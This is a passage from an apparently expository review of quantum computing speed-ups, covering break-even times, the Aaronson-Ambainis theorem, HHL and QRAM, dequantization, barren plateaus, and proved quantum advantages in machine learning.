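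Researchers have only begun to run full algorithms on error-corrected qubits. Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase ran two well-known algorithms, and the larger used 12 logical qubits, according to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026). The components were fault-tolerant, meaning that a single failure could not spoil the result, but the teams did not show that the whole computation was fault-tolerant.

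### When a quadratic speed-up pays off

A quantum computer with a quadratic speed-up eventually overtakes any ordinary machine if the problem is large enough. What matters in practice is how long both machines would have to run before that happens. Suppose that an ordinary computer checks 10^15 candidates a second, a quantum computer makes 10^4 checks a second, and a search that takes N ordinary checks takes √N quantum ones. The two finish together when

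N / 10^15 = √N / 10^4,

which gives √N = 10^11 and N = 10^22. Both machines then need 10^7 seconds, or 116 days. On any smaller problem, the ordinary computer is faster.

In general, the break-even time in seconds is C/Q^2, where C is the number of checks an ordinary computer makes per second and Q is the number a quantum computer makes per second. Because Q is squared, a quantum computer ten times as fast breaks even in a hundredth of the time. The table also shows a cluster of 10,000 ordinary machines and a quartic speed-up, which reduces the number of steps to its fourth root.

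| Quantum checks per second | Quadratic, one machine | Quadratic, 10,000 machines | Quartic, one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 million years | 13 billion years | 3.2 hours |
| 1,000 | 32 years | 320,000 years | 10 seconds |
| 10,000 | 116 days | 3,200 years | 0.5 seconds |
| 100,000 | 28 hours | 32 years | 0.02 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 116 days | 0.001 seconds |

The example favours the quantum computer by treating each check as a single operation. Checking a delivery schedule might take thousands. If a check takes m operations on either machine, the break-even time is m times as long, so at 1,000 operations per check it rises from 116 days to about 320 years. Exponential speed-ups depend much less on such details. If an ordinary computer needs 2^n steps and a quantum computer needs n^3, the two machines in the example break even at n = 54, after about 16 seconds.

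Two well-known papers reached similar conclusions with more detailed models. In *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2021), Babbush, McClean and colleagues estimated the overhead of error correction and made optimistic assumptions elsewhere. They still found poor prospects for quadratic speed-ups, but significantly better ones for quartic speed-ups. They did not rule out that dramatically better error correction would change the result. In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (2023), Hoefler, Häner and Troyer examined a scenario close to this, a future machine with 10,000 logical qubits and logical operations that take 10 microseconds. They compared it with a single GPU and looked for problems where it would break even within two weeks. Many often-cited applications did not, even under these generous assumptions.

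The simple formula helps explain why. A quantum computer whose logical operations take 10 microseconds each can do 100,000 a second if they run one after another. It would break even within two weeks with an ordinary computer doing 10^15 operations a second only if each check took 12 operations or fewer.

Hardware has improved since those papers, but mostly in ways that don't affect this calculation. The Helios results suggest that a logical qubit may need fewer physical ones, which would make a quantum computer smaller and cheaper. But the logical operations that Proctor and colleagues measured were about 20,000 times slower than Hoefler and colleagues assumed. Superconducting machines could be much faster, since Willow's physical operations ran about 66,000 times as fast as those on Helios. They would first need enough good qubits to form large codes, though. Ordinary chips are also improving.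 If their speed grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, as Epoch AI found for AI chips, quantum computers must get 26% faster each year to keep the break-even time the same. The case against quadratic speed-ups therefore still holds. New algorithms could do more to change the outlook. Huang and colleagues mention a recent speed-up that is better than quadratic, for a standard problem of finding a hidden rule in noisy data.

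### Why large speed-ups need structure

Shor's algorithm works because the sequence of remainders repeats. In November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof that, for one broad class of questions, exponential savings are impossible without a pattern of this kind. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had proposed the underlying mathematical statement in the late 2000s. PSI's AI system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof, and the proof checker Lean verified it.

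PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) compares how many lookups ordinary and quantum computers need to answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of 0s and 1s. An ordinary computer reads one bit per lookup, while a quantum computer can spread one lookup over many positions in superposition. For almost all strings, an ordinary computer can closely estimate the quantum computer's probability of answering yes, and the number of lookups it needs grows at most as a fixed power of the number the quantum computer uses. An exponential saving in lookups is therefore possible only on rare strings.

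The argument turns the quantum computer's behaviour into a formula. After T looks, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits of the string, and no term multiplies more than 2T bits together. PSI gives an example with four bits:

0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃.

Changing the fourth bit moves the value by 0.5, far more than any other bit, so an ordinary computer should read that bit first. If the bit is 1, the value lies between 0.6 and 0.9, and if it is 0, between 0.1 and 0.4. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that, however long the string is, every such polynomial has a bit with substantial influence unless the polynomial's value hardly varies. The ordinary computer can keep reading the most influential remaining bit until the value is nearly settled. PSI's proof guarantees that some bit has enough influence at each step for this to take few looks.

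The theorem covers only yes-or-no questions. In 2022 Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found an exponential quantum speed-up on random inputs for a different kind of task, in which the computer has to produce a solution that is easy to check. The theorem also does not rule out smaller speed-ups, including quadratic ones. It has no effect on Shor's algorithm, whose input is highly patterned, or on simulations of physics and chemistry, which generally don't involve looking things up in a string. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, criticises a claim on social media that the theorem ended the dream of quantum supremacy.

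### Where an advantage is established

Huang, Preskill and colleagues treat a mathematical proof as the strongest evidence of quantum advantage. Such proofs exist for some communication tasks and for games in which separated players share entangled particles, whose measurement results are linked in ways no classical system can reproduce. Evidence that quantum computers are faster usually depends on an unproved but widely believed assumption, such as that factoring is hard for classical computers. Another such case is simulating how a quantum system cools until no small change can lower its energy. Quantum computers can do this efficiently, and classical computers cannot unless they can efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can.

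Experiments have gone furthest with random circuit sampling, which means running a random sequence of operations and measuring the resulting bits. Huang and colleagues cite a run on 103 of Willow's qubits that took minutes and would take a classical computer far longer than the age of the universe. The output has no known use, and it is hard to check for the same reason it is hard to produce. IBM and the University of Chicago addressed the checking problem in July 2026 with circuits designed to reveal their own errors. InternetUA's *Усього за 15 хвилин. Квантовий комп’ютер IBM вирішив задачу* (2026) reports that their run used 70 logical qubits and 468 T gates and took 15 minutes.

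Claims that a quantum computer has outperformed classical ones can be overturned. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* describes a quantum simulation of a magnetic material that beat brute-force classical methods. Other researchers then reproduced its results with classical methods that made better use of the problem's structure. *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (2026) argues that the best sampling experiments have withstood such challenges, but reports that less than half of the research community seemed convinced. It also says that no experiment so far has been relevant to a practical problem beyond demonstrating the advantage itself.

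Simulating materials and molecules is a leading candidate for the first useful quantum advantage, because quantum computers can represent their behaviour directly. But classical methods for these problems are improving too, partly through machine learning, and Huang and colleagues think it is hard to predict which materials classical methods will remain unable to simulate.

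## Proposed quantum speed-ups for machine learning

A quantum computer that could learn from ordinary data faster than a digital one would be useful far beyond physics and chemistry. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this since 2008. The usual case for them has five premises:

1. Learning from data reduces to linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices.
2. Quantum computers can do linear algebra exponentially faster than ordinary ones.
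3. They can load the data cheaply.
4. They can read out the useful part of the answer cheaply.
5. No ordinary method does as well under the same conditions.

### Which kinds of learning are linear algebra

Several standard methods consist mainly of solving linear equations. One is Gaussian process regression, which predicts a value and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. It has to invert a matrix with one row and one column for every training example, so the work grows with the cube of the number of examples. With 100,000 examples this takes about 10^15 operations, or 15 seconds on the ordinary arithmetic units of an H100 at their peak. With 10 million examples it would take almost half a year.

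Neural networks fit the premise less well. Most of their arithmetic is matrix multiplication, but a nonlinear function follows each layer. Quantum gates act linearly on amplitudes, so these nonlinear steps need additional techniques. Training also makes a long series of small adjustments instead of solving one set of equations. *Accelerating Inference for Multilayer Neural Networks with Quantum Computers* (2025) proposes a speed-up for running neural networks, but not for training them.

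### Solving equations with a quantum computer

Most of these proposals build on an algorithm known as HHL, after the initials of Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd (2008), in *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations*. Given a matrix A and a list of numbers b, it looks for the list x that satisfies Ax = b. Take two equations:

0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ = 1
0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂ = 0

The matrix stretches the direction (1, 1) by a factor of 1 and the direction (1, −1) by a factor of 0.5. HHL uses these factors, called eigenvalues, to undo the stretching:

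1. The computer stores b = (1, 0) as the amplitudes of a qubit.
2. A procedure called phase estimation splits b into 0.5 × (1, 1) and 0.5 × (1, −1), and records each part's stretch factor in other qubits.
3. The computer rotates an extra qubit by an amount that depends on the factor, so that its amplitude for 1 is 0.5 for the first part and 1 for the second. This has the effect of dividing each part by its factor.
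4. It erases the record of the factors by running step 2 backwards, then measures the extra qubit. A result of 1, which has a probability of 62.5% here, leaves the first qubit with amplitudes in the ratio 1.5 to −0.5. That is the solution. After a result of 0, the computer has to start again.

The solution to N equations fits in about log₂ N qubits, so a trillion unknowns need only 40. HHL's running time also grows with the logarithm of N. It grows with the square of the sparsity, which is the number of non-zero entries in each row, and with the square of the condition number, which is the ratio of the largest stretch factor to the smallest (2 in the example). It is also inversely proportional to the permitted error. According to *Quantum Linear System Solvers* (2024), later algorithms scale better with sparsity, condition number and error.

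The table gives rough times for solving equations with 10 non-zero entries per row, a condition number of 100 and an error of 1%. The times leave out constant factors and are based on the speeds assumed in the previous section, 10^15 steps a second for the ordinary computer and 10,000 for the quantum one. The ordinary computer uses conjugate gradients, a standard method for sparse equations.

| Number of equations | Ordinary method | HHL | Later quantum methods |
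|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 0.5 microseconds | 2 days | 9 seconds |
| 10^12 | 0.5 seconds | 5 days | 18 seconds |
| 10^18 | 5 days | 7 days | 28 seconds |

Even an exponential speed-up therefore helps only when the problem is very large. A high condition number also slows the quantum methods more than it slows conjugate gradients, a classical method. If the condition number rose from 100 to a million, the later quantum methods would take 10,000 times as long and conjugate gradients only 100 times as long. Harrow and colleagues showed that no quantum method could reduce this slowdown much unless quantum computers could solve a vastly larger class of problems than anyone expects.

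The second premise is still true in an important sense. Harrow and colleagues proved that any quantum computation can be rewritten as a system of linear equations for HHL to solve. An ordinary method that always matched HHL could therefore simulate every quantum computer efficiently, which most experts think is impossible. But Aaronson pointed out in *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms* (2015) that the equations produced by this rewriting are extremely artificial. The proof gives no reason to think that equations from real data are as hard for ordinary computers to solve.

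### Loading the data

The largest system in the table has 10^19 non-zero entries, which would take up 20 million terabytes at 16 bits each. If a quantum computer had to read them one by one, the reading alone would cancel its speed advantage. Most proposals therefore assume a quantum random access memory, or QRAM, which can look up many addresses in superposition. Suppose four cells hold the bits 1, 0, 0 and 1. If the memory receives all four addresses in superposition, with amplitude 0.5 each, it attaches the right bit to each address in a single lookup.

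The best-known design for quantum random access memory (QRAM), from 2008, sends the address down a binary tree of switches to the cells. In an ordinary memory, a lookup in a billion cells has to set only the 30 switches on one path. In a QRAM, the address may be a superposition of all the paths. The machine cannot check which paths are in use without destroying the superposition, so the control system has to operate every switch for every lookup.

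A lookup can still be fast, because the switches on each level work at the same time, but a fast QRAM for a billion bits (125 megabytes) needs at least a billion logical qubits. At the 541 physical qubits per logical qubit estimated earlier from the Helios results, that is about 500 billion physical qubits. Another design needs only about 30 extra qubits, but it goes through the cells one at a time, so each lookup would take 28 hours at 10,000 steps a second.

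Jaques and Rattew (2023) also argue, in *QRAM*, that a large QRAM comes with a very large parallel computer, because error correction requires ordinary processors in proportion to the number of qubits. To apply a polynomial of degree k to a matrix, a general quantum algorithm needs at least about k lookups, and an ordinary algorithm needs k multiplications of the matrix by a vector. The QRAM's control processors could do each multiplication about as quickly as the QRAM could answer a lookup, so the quantum algorithm would generally have little advantage. Jaques and Rattew found one set of assumptions under which some advantage remains for sparse matrices, where long wires are costly but signals cross them instantly, though they consider it probably the least realistic case they studied.

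The argument doesn't apply to a "passive" QRAM, whose switches would need no outside control, or far less than one action per cell. But standard error correction would make the memory active again, so the switches would have to be very reliable on their own. The tree design helps because a switch near the bottom handles only a small part of the superposition, so its errors do little damage. The noisy memory would still have to exchange data with an error-corrected computer. *From Bits to Qubits* (Zhang, Rattew and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Dalzell and colleagues as the most promising way to do this. The method combines several noisy lookups and changes the memory's contents between them. Its quantum work grows very slowly with the size of the memory, but its classical work still grows in proportion to it.

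Defenders reply that this may be good enough. Ordinary computer memory is also active, because its chips need constant refreshing, yet it usually draws less power than the processor it serves. *Accelerating Inference for Multilayer Neural Networks with Quantum Computers* calls a QRAM that needs similarly little power "practically passive". Zhang and colleagues see this as one of the most feasible routes to a useful QRAM. Small tables are already useful. Jaques and Rattew note that algorithms for factoring and chemistry look up data in tables of about 2^15 to 2^25 bits, and that published estimates of the resources these algorithms need already include everything each lookup requires.

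Some problems don't need the memory because a formula generates the data. In 2013, Clader, Jacobs and Sprouse used HHL to calculate how radio waves scatter off an object with a regular shape. Even for this problem, they could not rule out an equally fast method for an ordinary computer. Aaronson knew of no other attempt at the time to work out an application of HHL from start to finish. Photographs, text and customer records have no such formula. Quantum oracle sketching, which the next section covers, instead builds the quantum operations from a stream of data samples.

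### Reading out the answer

HHL leaves the solution in the amplitudes of its qubits. A solution with a trillion unknowns takes 40 qubits. Measuring them gives 40 bits and destroys the state, so learning every value would take at least a trillion runs. Reading out the 70 billion weights of a language model this way would take at least 70 billion runs, or about 38,000 years at 17 seconds per run.

Some learning tasks require only a single property of the solution, which is much faster to find than the whole solution. A support vector machine, for example, sorts items into two classes by drawing a boundary between them. To classify a new item, the computer only has to determine which side of the boundary it falls on, which it can do by estimating the overlap between two quantum states. The number of repetitions is inversely proportional to the permitted error, so an error of 1% would take about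 100 repetitions and turn the 18 seconds in the table into half an hour.

The quantum computer also has to repeat the procedure for every prediction. In Gaussian process regression, an ordinary computer inverts the matrix once and can reuse the result for any number of predictions. The readout premise therefore holds best when users need a few numbers from a very large calculation. *Quantum machine learning via quantum linear algebra*, a survey chapter that works through three learning tasks in detail, found no full estimate of the resources needed for any specific task.

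### Ewin Tang's recommendation algorithm

In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm that seemed to satisfy all five premises. It recommends products from a table of which users like which products, the problem that Netflix and Amazon face. Its running time grows only with powers of the logarithms of the numbers of users and products. Its output is a single recommendation, so readout is easy. It assumes that tastes follow a few common patterns, which makes the table "low-rank".

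Aaronson asked Ewin Tang, an undergraduate at the University of Texas, to prove that no ordinary algorithm could match the quantum recommendation algorithm. After a year of failed attempts, Tang found one that did. In July 2018, when Tang was 18, Aaronson wrote in *Customers who liked this quantum recommendation engine might also like its dequantization* that the result was "both a defeat and a victory" for the field.

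The explanation lies in how the quantum algorithm stores the table. It uses a tree of partial sums, which lets it prepare its states quickly. Suppose a user's scores for four products are 3, 0, 4 and 0. The tree holds their squares, 9, 0, 16 and 0, then the sums of each pair, 9 and 16, and the total, 25. A quantum computer can use the tree to prepare a state with amplitudes 0.6, 0, 0.8 and 0. Measuring it gives the first product with probability 36% and the third with probability 64%. An ordinary computer can use the same tree and random numbers to pick products with the same probabilities. It starts at the top, goes left with probability 9/25 and right with probability 16/25, and continues down to a product. For a million products this takes about 20 steps.

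Such samples can replace other quantum steps too. Suppose a second user's amplitudes are 0.8, 0, 0.6 and 0. The overlap between the two users is (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.6) = 0.96. To estimate it, a classical computer draws products at random as before and divides the second user's amplitude for each product by the first user's. It gets 0.8/0.6 in 36% of draws and 0.6/0.8 in 64%. These ratios average 0.96. An error of 1% takes roughly 10,000 draws, compared with about 100 repetitions on a quantum computer, so the quantum advantage is now quadratic instead of exponential.

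Tang's algorithm uses the same kind of sampling to pick out a small part of the table. Because the table is low-rank, this part is enough to reveal the common patterns. Researchers call removing a quantum speed-up in this way dequantization. The technique requires fast access to individual entries and a fast way to sample entries in proportion to their squares. Data stored as a plain list must first be put into a tree structure, but the quantum algorithm needs the same preparation.

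The algorithm's guaranteed running time had exponents of 33 and 24, far too large for practical use. Aaronson expected the algorithm to run much faster than guaranteed, and later researchers improved the bounds. *Quantum machine learning via quantum linear algebra* notes that these sampling methods are still not used in practice. They matter mainly as evidence that the quantum advantage came from how the data was stored.

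### Which speed-ups survive

Tang and others soon extended the approach to most of the learning algorithms based on quantum linear algebra. The survey chapter's three examples show what remains if both kinds of computer have comparable access to the data:

| Task | Remaining quantum advantage |
|---|---|
| Finding the nearest cluster for a data point | Quadratic |
| Support vector machine, least-squares version | A fixed power, possibly a large one |
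| Gaussian process regression, dense matrix | At most a fixed power |
| Gaussian process regression, sparse matrix | Possibly exponential, compared with sampling methods |

The remaining gaps can be wide. For one general family of problems, a quantum algorithm needs about k lookups, while the running time of the leading sampling method grows as k^9. As the previous section showed, speed-ups better than quadratic have much more realistic break-even times. However, these comparisons assume that the QRAM uses few resources. If the QRAM has to be active, Jaques and Rattew's argument about its control processors also applies to these gaps.

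An exponential advantage seems to need a sparse matrix with a low condition number and a very large sum of squared entries, because classical sampling methods slow down as that sum grows. The matrices that describe a quantum computer's operations have these properties, but the survey chapter leaves open whether interesting learning problems do. Classical methods designed for sparse matrices might also do better than sampling.

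Aaronson gives a case where sampling provably fails. The task is to compare one list of n numbers with the Fourier transform of another, which expresses that second list as a sum of waves. Every number in the transform depends on the whole second list, so an algorithm can learn almost nothing from a few samples. If the lists are random, any classical algorithm needs about √n steps, up to a logarithmic factor, while a quantum computer needs only about log n. Nobody has yet found an important learning task of this form.

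### Training a quantum circuit

Another approach uses quantum circuits as models and trains them in much the same way as neural networks. It does not use HHL and usually does not use QRAM. Some gates in the circuit rotate qubits by angles that depend on the input, and others rotate them by trainable angles. The quantum computer runs the circuit many times and averages the measurements to get the output. An ordinary computer then adjusts the trainable angles to reduce the error.

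In the simplest case, one qubit starts at 0 and the circuit rotates it by an input angle x and a trainable angle θ. The output is the average measurement, counting 0 as +1 and 1 as −1, which equals cos(x + θ). With both angles at 30°, the output is 0.5. To find how θ affects the output, the computer runs the circuit with θ set 90° higher and then 90° lower than its current value, which gives −0.87 and 0.87. Half the difference, −0.87, is the gradient, so a small increase in θ lowers the output.

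This standard method needs two sets of runs for every trainable angle. A circuit with a million angles would need two million sets to calculate one round of corrections. In a neural network, a single backward pass calculates all the corrections and takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass.

### Barren plateaus

The gradients can also become too small to measure. Suppose 50 qubits each have one trainable angle, and training aims to make all 50 measure as 0. If the angles start at random, the probability of this result is on average 1 in 2^50, or about 1 in 10^15, and changing one angle slightly makes almost no visible difference. At 10,000 runs a second, it would typically take more than 3,000 years for the result to appear once. Researchers call this problem a barren plateau. The gradients shrink exponentially as the number of qubits grows, so they no longer provide a usable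 direction for adjusting the angles. The problem affects many deep circuits with random starting angles, whatever the aim of training.

The problem goes away in this example if the score is instead the fraction of qubits that measure as 0. Changing one angle can then shift the score by up to 0.01 per radian, which is easy to detect. But these qubits never interact, so an ordinary computer can calculate the score one qubit at a time.

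Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues argued in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* (2025) that something similar often happens when qubits do interact. The circuits known to avoid barren plateaus typically do so because their behaviour is confined to a small part of the exponentially large space of amplitudes. An ordinary computer can often keep track of that part, sometimes with help from a few initial measurements on a quantum computer. This pattern appears across known designs, but nobody has proved that it always holds. A circuit might still train successfully from a well-chosen starting point, even if most of its settings lie on a plateau.

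### Which circuits might still have an advantage

Masot-Llima, Gil-Fuster and colleagues (2025), in *Prospects for quantum advantage in machine learning from the representability of functions*, sort trained circuits by what an ordinary computer can do with them. Their classes are nested, so each includes the ones above it:

| Class | What an ordinary computer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calculate the output for any input and any settings | Circuits with few layers, or with very few T gates |
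| 2 | Calculate the output once it has the right formula, though the settings may not reveal that formula | Some circuits that apply the trainable gates before the input |
| 3 | Nothing efficient in general | Deep circuits with many T gates |

A circuit in Class 1 offers no advantage, because an ordinary computer can copy every step of its training. The typical Class 2 circuit produces a weighted sum of known functions, such as

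output = c₀ + c₁ cos(πx) + c₂ sin(πx).

Computing the weights from the circuit's angles may be hard, but an ordinary computer can skip the circuit and fit the weights directly to the training data. The resulting model fits that data at least as well as the circuit could. It might do worse on new data if the circuit's restrictions suit the problem, so the circuit could still have an advantage.

Class 3 is the main open case. Some of its circuits have a proven advantage under standard assumptions, but the proofs concern problems built from cryptography, such as finding discrete logarithms. Masot-Llima and colleagues warn that a circuit can belong to Class 3 because of a few difficult settings that training would almost never reach. With typical settings, or with enough noise, an ordinary computer may be able to approximate the circuit well.

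In *Potential and limitations of random Fourier features for dequantizing quantum machine learning*, Sweke, Recio-Armengol and colleagues studied a non-quantum method that randomly picks some of the waves a quantum circuit could produce and fits their weights to the data. Whether this method can match the circuit depends on the learning problem, the circuit's design and how the method chooses the waves. Designers can use these conditions to rule out circuits before building them.

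### Tests on ordinary data

*Better than classical?* (2024), by Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld of the quantum computing company Xanadu, is probably the largest comparison of quantum models with ordinary machine learning methods. They tested 12 popular quantum models on 160 datasets from six kinds of classification task. Standard machine learning models, with little tuning, did better overall. Removing entanglement from the quantum models often left their accuracy unchanged or improved it, so their accuracy probably did not come from their quantum features.

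These results count against claims that quantum models are already useful, but they provide little evidence about large machines. Bowles and colleagues simulated their quantum models on ordinary computers, which limits the number of qubits. Storing every amplitude of 30 qubits takes about 17 gigabytes, and 50 qubits would take about 18 million gigabytes. Researchers therefore often compress images to a handful of numbers first, which may remove information that a larger model could have used. Even if the quantum models had won, such a test would not have shown a quantum speed-up, because an ordinary computer ran them.

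Defenders of quantum machine learning also argue that quantum circuits might develop as neural networks did. Neural networks succeeded in practice long before theory could explain why, and researchers could not test them at scale until the hardware existed. But neural networks could already do useful work on small computers, such as reading handwritten digits in the 1990s, and quantum models have no comparable record on ordinary data. Masot-Llima and colleagues doubt that trial and error will be enough, and argue that a reliable advantage has to start from a problem whose known structure makes it hard for ordinary computers.

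## Learning tasks where a quantum advantage has been proved

Researchers have proved that quantum learners have an advantage on data constructed to show one, on data from quantum experiments, and on ordinary data when the learner has too little memory to store them. In the results below, the quantum learner needs less memory or fewer samples than a classical one, and the proofs don't rest on unproved assumptions such as the difficulty of factoring.

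### Data constructed to favour a quantum model

*Arbitrary Polynomial Separations in Trainable Quantum Machine Learning* (Anschuetz and Gao, January 2026) describes a family of tasks that involve modelling sequences of ordinary symbols. It proves that classical neural networks, including transformers, need more memory for these tasks than a quantum network does. The memory a classical network needs can grow as any fixed power of the memory the quantum network needs. If the power is 3, for example, a task that takes a quantum network 100 units of memory takes a classical one about a million. The quantum networks can also be trained efficiently, so they avoid the barren plateaus described earlier.

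The advantage comes from contextuality, a property of quantum systems in which the result of a measurement can depend on which other measurements are made with it. Anschuetz and Gao compare this to ambiguity in language, where the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. They suggest that quantum models might suit other ambiguous sequences, but their proof covers only the tasks they designed.

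### Learning from quantum experiments

Measuring a quantum state destroys information that no later computation can recover. A learner that can entangle or store quantum states before measuring them may therefore need far fewer samples than one that receives only measurement results.

*Quantum learning advantage on a scalable photonic platform* (Liu, Brunel and colleagues, *Science*, September 2025) shows how large the difference can be. The team studied an optical process that randomly shifts the amplitude and phase of light in 100 modes, which are separate channels such as successive pulses. The task was to learn the probabilities of different combinations of shifts. The uncertainty principle prevents anyone from measuring both properties of a single beam exactly, so the team used pairs of entangled beams. One beam in each pair went through the process and the other served as a reference.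 Because the noise in the two beams was linked, measuring them together cancelled much of it.

The entanglement was imperfect and reduced the noise only to about a third of its usual level. Even so, the team needed about 630 billion times fewer samples (11.8 orders of magnitude) than a conventional scheme without entanglement. That is equivalent to a reduction of only 1.31 times per mode, compounded over 100 modes. *Entanglement-enabled advantage for learning a bosonic random displacement channel* (Oh, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had already proved that any scheme without an entangled quantum memory needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of modes.

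It is less clear where such data would come from in practice. Google researchers Tomašev, McClean and Bausch note in their review *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (2026) that most quantum sensors today rely on single particles or groups of independent ones, while the largest advantages need states of many particles. Moving those states into a quantum computer is also difficult. But *Fault-tolerant quantum processing of physical experiments* (2026) proves that an error-corrected computer can take in noisy states and keep an exponential advantage, even if loading them adds more noise than measuring them directly would.

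Tomašev and colleagues expect quantum computers to be useful earlier for generating training data for ordinary AI models, such as data about molecules that are hard to simulate or measure. Training would still run on ordinary chips.

### Classifying ordinary data with little memory

In *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (April 2026), Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues proved that a quantum computer needs exponentially less memory than a classical one for some tasks on data that doesn't arrive as quantum states, such as text, photographs and customer records. The proof assumes that the learner sees one random example at a time, updates its memory and discards the example. It covers solving linear equations, sorting items into two classes, and dimension reduction, which summarises many features of an item in a few numbers.

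The classification theorem concerns a form of support vector machine. Suppose there are N labelled items with D features each, such as the words that appear in a film review. A quantum computer can learn to classify new items from roughly N examples, and the number of qubits it needs grows only as a power of the logarithm of D. An ordinary computer with the same number of examples cannot do this, even with unlimited computing time, if its memory grows as a power of D below 1, such as D^0.99.

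The theorem applies only when each item has few non-zero features, the equations have a low condition number, a linear rule fits the labels reasonably well, and the new item is not too close to the boundary between the classes.

Zhao and colleagues proved a further quantum advantage for data that drift, such as reviews whose vocabulary changes while the rule separating good reviews from bad ones stays about the same. On such data, an ordinary computer with too little memory needs a number of examples that grows faster than any fixed power of N.

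### How quantum oracle sketching works

Zhao and colleagues look up data in superposition without a QRAM, using a method they call quantum oracle sketching. In the simplest case, the data are a list of bits, and a lookup has to flip the sign of the amplitude at every position that holds a 1. Amplitudes can also have an angle, called a phase, and turning it by 180° flips the sign.

Suppose that four positions hold the bits 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the computer will use 4,000 random samples:

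1. All four positions start with an amplitude of 0.5.
2. A sample arrives, such as "position 4 holds 1". The computer turns the phase of that position's amplitude by 0.18°. If the sampled bit is 0, it does nothing.
3. The computer discards the sample and waits for the next one.
4. After 4,000 samples, each position has come up about 1,000 times. The amplitudes at positions 1 and 4 have turned by about 180°, which gives (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5).

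The result is approximate. If position 4 comes up 1,027 times, its amplitude turns by 185°. But each sample affects only one position, so the errors at different positions don't compound. The number of samples needed for a list of N bits is therefore proportional to N divided by the permitted error. A standard analysis of random rotations would give a figure of about N² samples, which would cancel the advantage.

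The computer needs new samples for every lookup, because the algorithm changes the quantum state in between. An algorithm with Q lookups must also make each one Q times as accurate to keep the total error the same. Each lookup then takes Q times as many samples, so the total grows with the square of Q:

samples ∝ N × Q² / permitted error.

The number of samples needed grows with the square of the number of lookups, so an algorithm with 100 lookups needs 10,000 times as many samples as one with a single lookup. Zhao and colleagues proved that no method of building lookups from random samples can avoid this quadratic growth.

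The method also extends to vectors and matrices, so a quantum computer can use it to solve linear equations. To read out the result, the computer prepares the solution many times and measures it in randomly chosen ways. An ordinary computer stores the measurements as a compact model and can then classify any number of new items without the quantum computer.

### Why a small ordinary computer fails

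The proof uses tasks in which each useful piece of information is spread over blocks of N noisy samples. An ordinary computer has to carry what it learned from one block into the next, and S bits of memory can carry at most S bits. After M samples it has crossed about M/N boundaries between blocks, so it has gathered at most S × M/N bits. If the task requires C ordinary lookups' worth of information, S × M/N must be at least about C. The quantum method uses about N × Q² samples, and with that many samples the ordinary computer needs

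S ≥ C / Q², apart from constant factors.

For example, if a task takes a million ordinary lookups but only 10 quantum ones, the ordinary computer needs at least 10,000 bits. If it takes 1,000 quantum lookups, which is a quadratic speed-up, the minimum falls to one bit, so the proof shows no advantage. Zhao and colleagues therefore started from a problem related to Aaronson's Fourier-transform problem, described in the previous section, where the gap between ordinary and quantum lookups is close to the largest possible. They then showed that a classification task can encode this problem.

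The quantum method works on any dataset that meets the theorem's conditions. The proof that an ordinary program needs a large memory to work on all of these datasets relies on specially constructed cases. An ordinary program written only for film reviews might need less memory, because it could exploit patterns that the constructed cases lack.

### Film reviews and blood cells

Zhao and colleagues estimated the memory saving on real data, using IMDb film reviews and measurements of gene activity in individual blood cells. They compared how much memory different methods need to reach the same accuracy, counting logical qubits for quantum computers and stored numbers for ordinary ones.

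A made-up dataset shows where the saving comes from. Suppose there are a million reviews and a million different words and phrases, with about 100 in each review and none in more than 60,000 reviews. The qubit count below comes from the formula that Zhao and colleagues used:

| Method | What it stores | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum oracle sketching | A quantum state over positions in the data | 63 logical qubits |
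| Ordinary streaming | One weight per word or phrase | 1 million numbers |
| Ordinary method that keeps the dataset | Every non-zero entry | 100 million numbers |

If all the quantities in this example doubled, the quantum computer would need only three more qubits. On the real datasets, it needed fewer than 60 qubits. It was about 10,000 times smaller than the machines needed for the streaming methods, and about a million times smaller than those needed for methods that store the whole dataset in ordinary memory or in QRAM.

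To get these figures, Zhao and colleagues calculated the exact solution directly and assigned its accuracy to the quantum method, because the theory guarantees that the method approaches that solution. They didn't use a quantum computer, and the full quantum circuits would be too large to simulate on an ordinary one. They gave every method as many samples and as much time as it needed. The qubit counts cover the prediction of a single item, and each further prediction would require another run on new samples.

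The ordinary streaming methods saved memory by merging words or genes at random, which lowered their accuracy. Better methods, which track the most informative features, were up to 7 percentage points more accurate at intermediate memory sizes but still needed orders of magnitude more memory to match the exact solution. Zhao and colleagues did not test methods tuned to particular datasets. The memory saving would presumably also be smaller for a user who could accept slightly lower accuracy.

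At this scale, the saving is less valuable than a comparison of qubits with stored numbers suggests. The million weights in the made-up example take up 4 megabytes at 32 bits each, about 1/20,000 of an H100's memory. At the earlier estimate of 541 physical qubits per logical qubit, the 63 logical qubits would require about 34,000 physical qubits, about 350 times as many as Helios has.

### Time and hardware

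The quantum computer also has to process every sample. With a million entries, 100 lookups and a permitted error of 10%, the formula gives about 10^11 samples if its constant factor is one. At 10,000 samples a second, that would take about 116 days. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer with enough memory may be faster. Many of the rotations can be done in any order, so future machines might do some of them in parallel.

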